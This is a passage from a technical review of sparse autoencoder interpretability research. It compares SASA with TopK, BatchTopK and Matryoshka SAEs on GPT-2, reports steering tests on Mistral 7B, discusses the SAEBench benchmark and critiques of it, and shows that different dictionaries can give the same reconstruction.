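The main experiment used GPT-2 Small and compared SASA with three baselines: a TopK SAE, a BatchTopK SAE and a Matryoshka SAE. SASA had 4,096 groups of six directions, with 20 groups active per token. Each baseline had the same total of 24,576 directions, with a target of 120 active latents, and trained on the same 300 million tokens. The BatchTopK SAE applies its limit to a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more latents than others. The Matryoshka SAE also has to rebuild activations from smaller parts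 of its dictionary.

| | SASA | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | 98.7% | 99.7% (BatchTopK) |
| Full absorption of first-letter concepts (lower is better) | 8.7% | 21.4% (BatchTopK) |
| Mean absorption in ten concept families (lower is better) | 23.9% | 46.4% (Matryoshka) |
| Predicting the member of a family, such as the weekday | 86.2% | 68.9% (BatchTopK) |
| Automated interpretability | 83.2% | 88.4% (Matryoshka) |

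The first-letter result is the fairest comparison, because the researchers scored individual numbers for every method. In the family absorption test, they compared a whole SASA group with single latents, which favours the group. The prediction test allowed each method six directions, but the researchers chose the latents by how well they detected the whole family. A latent that responds only to "Monday" is a poor detector of weekdays, so they may have left out the latents that best identify individual members.

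Reducing the groups from six directions to two raised mean first-letter absorption only from 11.3% to 13.9%, but it raised family absorption from 23.9% to 43.4%. Most of the first-letter advantage therefore doesn't depend on large groups.

SASA's better grouping came with a larger remainder. It left 1.3% of the loss unrecovered, over four times as much as BatchTopK, and this scale makes such gaps look small. SASA also scored lower on interpretability, perhaps because several related values are hard to sum up in one description. One GPT-2 group responded to days, months, years and seasons, each in its own region. "Time words" may be a reasonable concept, but a user would have to study the positions inside the group to learn which word was present. Dalili and Mahdavi acknowledge that a learned subspace does not automatically have readable coordinates and that they often interpreted groups by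 hand.

Interventions on Mistral 7B indicate that the groups affect the output. Adding a vector from the month group at double strength raised the total probability of month names from 5.6% to 78.7%, while control vectors raised it to 8.3% at most. When the prompt called for a month, deleting the group's subspace from the activation lowered the probability from 86.1% to 40.9%. This remainder suggests that the group did not contain everything the model used to predict months, although later layers may also have recovered the information from other tokens.

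The block-sparse featurizer, another 2026 design, also selects whole groups. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) studies a version whose encoder is the decoder's transpose, so each group projects the activation onto its own subspace. A circle of colours can then activate as one concept. But separate projections count any overlap between active groups twice, which MCD's joint split avoids.

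### SAEBench: better reconstruction, mixed results elsewhere

Most SAE research has tried to lower the reconstruction error for a given number of active latents. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether lowering this error makes SAEs more useful. They trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs, with about 4,000 to 65,000 latents each, and scored them on eight metrics. The metrics measure, among other things, how well one latent detects a known concept, how often absorption occurs, and whether changing a few latents can make a model treat Paris as a city in Japan without changing the language it associates with Paris.

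With fewer than 100 active latents, BatchTopK had the best reconstruction on the language model Gemma-2-2B, and Matryoshka SAEs ranked fifth of the seven designs. But in the usual range of 40 to 200 active latents, Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight metrics. Larger dictionaries improved reconstruction and automated interpretability, but made absorption worse in every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka. Most designs also got worse at isolating concepts as dictionaries grew. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that feature splitting is the cause, which fits the result, but they did not test this directly.

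The benchmark also has weaknesses. Some of the Matryoshka advantage disappeared on a smaller model, Pythia-160M, and simpler methods without SAEs did better on several tasks. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026), who also worked on SAEBench, examined six of its evaluations and found that two failed. Spurious correlation removal deletes the latents for an unwanted clue, such as gender, and checks whether a biased classifier improves. Targeted probe perturbation deletes the latents for one class and checks whether other classes can still be detected. When the tests deleted 500 latents, both scores fell as SAEs trained for longer, which would suggest that training made them worse. With 50 deleted latents, the average score on targeted probe perturbation was 0.094, and two SAEs had to differ by 0.083 for a single comparison to be reliable.

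These failures weaken but do not refute the case that Matryoshka SAEs separate concepts better. The tests of detecting a single concept and changing a single fact held up better, and Chanin did not examine the absorption metric. Reconstruction error distinguished SAEs more clearly than any other metric in the audit, but it may still be the wrong thing to measure.

A newer comparison also finds that reconstruction is a poor guide to behaviour. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) tested how well the separate effects of latents predict their joint effect on the output, using six SAEs at one site in Gemma-3 1B. For three behaviours, the rank correlation between unexplained variance and errors in the direction of the joint effect was between −0.11 and −0.01, so a larger remainder was not associated with more such errors. Six SAEs in one model are limited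 evidence, but the result agrees with SAEBench.

### Different dictionaries with the same reconstruction

As with ICE's factorisations, even a perfect reconstruction does not determine the concepts. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves this for the simplest case, in which all activations lie on one line. Suppose the line runs along (1, 0, 0). One TopK SAE uses the concept vectors (0.1, 0.995, 0) and (0.1, −0.995, 0), and another uses (0.1, 0, 0.995) and (0.1, 0, −0.995). When both of its latents are 10, each SAE reconstructs the activation (2, 0, 0) exactly, although its concept vectors are almost orthogonal to the other SAE's.

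With class weights of (1, 2, 0), the logit is 2. The relevances are 20.9 and −18.9 in the first SAE, but 1 and 1 in the second. Deleting one latent would also be misleading, because it leaves an activation such as (1, 9.95, 0), far from anything the network produces. A penalty on the size of the latents would favour the single vector (1, 0, 0), but TopK SAEs have no such penalty.

SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points can learn substantially different dictionaries. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) tried to reduce this instability for vision models by requiring every concept vector to be a weighted average of real activations. It reported that, in tests on four models, dictionaries from different runs became more similar without a loss of reconstruction quality. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) disputes the gain in stability. The original runs started with the same decoder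 values, so their dictionaries could end up similar without having converged on the same solution. The 2026 paper attributes the reported advantage to this shared start and to how the similarity measure was built, but leaves open whether the constraint has other benefits.
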